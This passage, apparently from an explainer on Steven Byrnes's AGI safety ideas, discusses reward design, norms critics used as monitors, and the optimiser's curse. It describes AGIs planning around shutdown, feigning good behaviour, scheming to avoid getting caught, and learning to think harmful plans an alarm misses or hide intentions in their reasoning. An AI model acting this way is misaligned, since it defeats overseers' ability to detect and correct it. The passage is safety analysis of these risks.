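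Engineers usually deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing its reward or its surroundings, and training it again. This works well today. When an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire, its designers could have added rewards for following the course. Byrnes expects the approach to fail once an agent can anticipate being switched off, because it would plan around that like any other obstacle. Until then, the developers might see only good behaviour and rising profits.

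One of Byrnes's readers was more hopeful, arguing that if an AGI currently behaves well, that behaviour is itself a force for keeping things as they are and might outweigh a tendency to drift towards something worse. Byrnes objected that good behaviour is poor evidence of good motives. He imagined a person locked in a neighbour's basement. They would pretend not to want to leave while the neighbour was watching, but it would be strange if they took the pretence so far that they tried to erase the wish itself.

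An AGI might also have preferences about its own motives. Byrnes considers an AGI that is supposed to obey the law. If it values obeying the law but doesn't value having that motive, it has a reason to get rid of a good motive. If it lacks the motive but values having it, it has a reason to acquire it, and people should want it to succeed. He expects an AGI's motives and its preferences about them to usually agree, because an AGI that wants to obey the law can see that keeping this desire will lead it to obey the law. People's motives often conflict with the motives they want to have, and he thinks these conflicts almost always come from pride or shame about how others see them.

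Byrnes hopes for an AGI that understands and approves of how people correct it. Early in training it would do neither, but it would be too incompetent to interfere. Later it would be competent enough to interfere but, with luck, would not want to. He calls the transition between these stages terrifying, and thinks it is unrealistic to make interference impossible for a highly intelligent AGI that wants to interfere.

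### When a reading becomes a reward

So far the AGI's critics have supplied readings for people and scores for plans. Engineers could also use a reading to set the reward, for example by subtracting 5 whenever the norms critic predicts a breach. Almost every reward researchers use is what Byrnes calls "behaviorist", meaning that it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. A reward based on a critic's reading would depend on what the agent is thinking.

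He sees a strong reason to try this. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that punishing visible lies and thefts eventually produces an AGI that wants to avoid getting caught. Tests that tempt the AGI to misbehave don't solve this problem. The AGI would be like a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. The prisoner has learned more about which escapes fail, but he still wants to be free. If a riot leaves the gates open and a bus is about to leave for a safe country, he will get on it.

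Byrnes thinks a reward model trained on people's judgements, as in today's chatbots, has the same weakness and also gives odd outputs for unfamiliar inputs, which a powerful learner would find and exploit. He considers current chatbots less dangerous because most of their abilities come from learning to imitate text and developers limit how far the reward can change them.

Using a reading as a reward changes what people can learn from the reading. Suppose an AGI has 10,000 thoughts about plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. An alarm on its norms critic goes off for 950 of the harmful thoughts and 450 of the 9,000 harmless ones. If the alarm doesn't go off, the chance that a plan is harmful is 50 in 8,600, or about 0.6 per cent.

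Now the engineers penalise the AGI whenever the alarm goes off. The AGI could respond as they want, by no longer thinking of harmful plans. It could also think of just as many harmful plans, but only kinds the alarm misses. The chance of harm when the alarm is silent would then be about 10 per cent. In both cases the alarm stops going off for harmful plans, so people who watch only the alarm can't tell which has happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about this, and Byrnes cites his warning as the reason many such schemes would fail. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that language models penalised for bad intentions in their written reasoning could learn to hide those intentions and still misbehave.

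Byrnes nevertheless thinks rewards based on an agent's thoughts are the only hope. He believes human kindness and guilt already work this way, with some of the brain's critics supplying information to the circuits that set rewards. A reader objected that his argument against ordinary rewards applies here too, since an AGI could learn to imitate the inner signs of sincerity as well as the outer ones. Byrnes partly agreed. Curiosity is also a reward that depends on the agent's thoughts, and he thinks it makes an AGI more dangerous. He had not yet explained why human social instincts would escape the problem.

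Until someone explains this, engineers have good reason to use some critics for rewards and different ones for checking. The checking critics would need to be trained on separate data, because a planner that had learned to avoid setting off one norms critic would probably also avoid setting off a near-copy of it.

### How far several critics and caution can help

A monitoring-only critic gives the planner nothing to learn from, but this protection is easy to lose. If people reject plans because of their readings and keep asking for new ones until one passes, they are filtering plans just as a veto would. With 1,000 versions of the harmful plan above, they would have the same 74 per cent chance of approving one.

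Developers can make a similar mistake with whole systems. Suppose they train an AGI, find that the critic predicts breaches, change something and train again. If each attempt produces a dangerous AGI with a 5 per cent chance of raising no alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attempts will raise none. An alarm is more useful as a reason to stop and find out what went wrong than as a test that the next version has to pass.

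Using several critics can reduce the optimiser's curse directly. The table shows the top-rated plan's score, again when all plans are worth 0, if the system uses one critic, the average of two, or the lower of two. The critics' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans considered | One critic | Average of two | Lower of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
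| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as Fujimoto and colleagues did, helps most when the AGI is choosing among many plans. With only one plan, it makes the AGI underestimate that plan's value.

But critics trained on the same data will share many of their errors. If half of the variance in each critic's error is shared by all of them, adding more critics cannot bring the average for the best of 1,000 plans below 2.3. Norms critics that had all learned to respond to seals, as in the office example, would give the same wrong score, and their agreement would make that score look more reliable. Engineers could make the errors less alike by training the critics on different examples or giving them different inputs.

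A pessimistic estimate lowers a plan's score according to how uncertain the critics are. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 9 with an uncertainty of 4, and a safer plan has an estimate of 5 with an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting the uncertainty once leaves the first plan ahead by 5 to 4, but subtracting it twice puts the safer plan ahead by 3 to 1. Engineers could also penalise any plan that is unlike the AGI's past experience. Byrnes points out that this would block new solutions as well as new ways of causing harm, and he isn't sure that anyone could build such a penalty.

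Because the AGI would drop any plan with a negative total, its critics would only need to score every catastrophic plan below 0 and enough useful plans above it. Byrnes imagines an AGI with peculiar values that is safe because it has an excellent detector for anything resembling murder, deception or things that would upset a lot of people. The detector could raise plenty of false alarms, but it must never miss a catastrophic plan, including a plan to change the detector.

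He also considered what would happen if an AGI had 50 motives, each with its own blind spots, and all the blind spots overlapped somewhere. He was optimistic that this would not be a big problem, partly because he expected a brain-like AGI to form concepts similar to people's, and partly because killing everyone would be such an extreme misreading of what people find acceptable, but he said he could be wrong. The Go programs give some reason for doubt. Replacing the network with one of a different design did not remove the weakness, and no Go player would have expected a superhuman program to lose a large group of stones that a beginner could see was surrounded.
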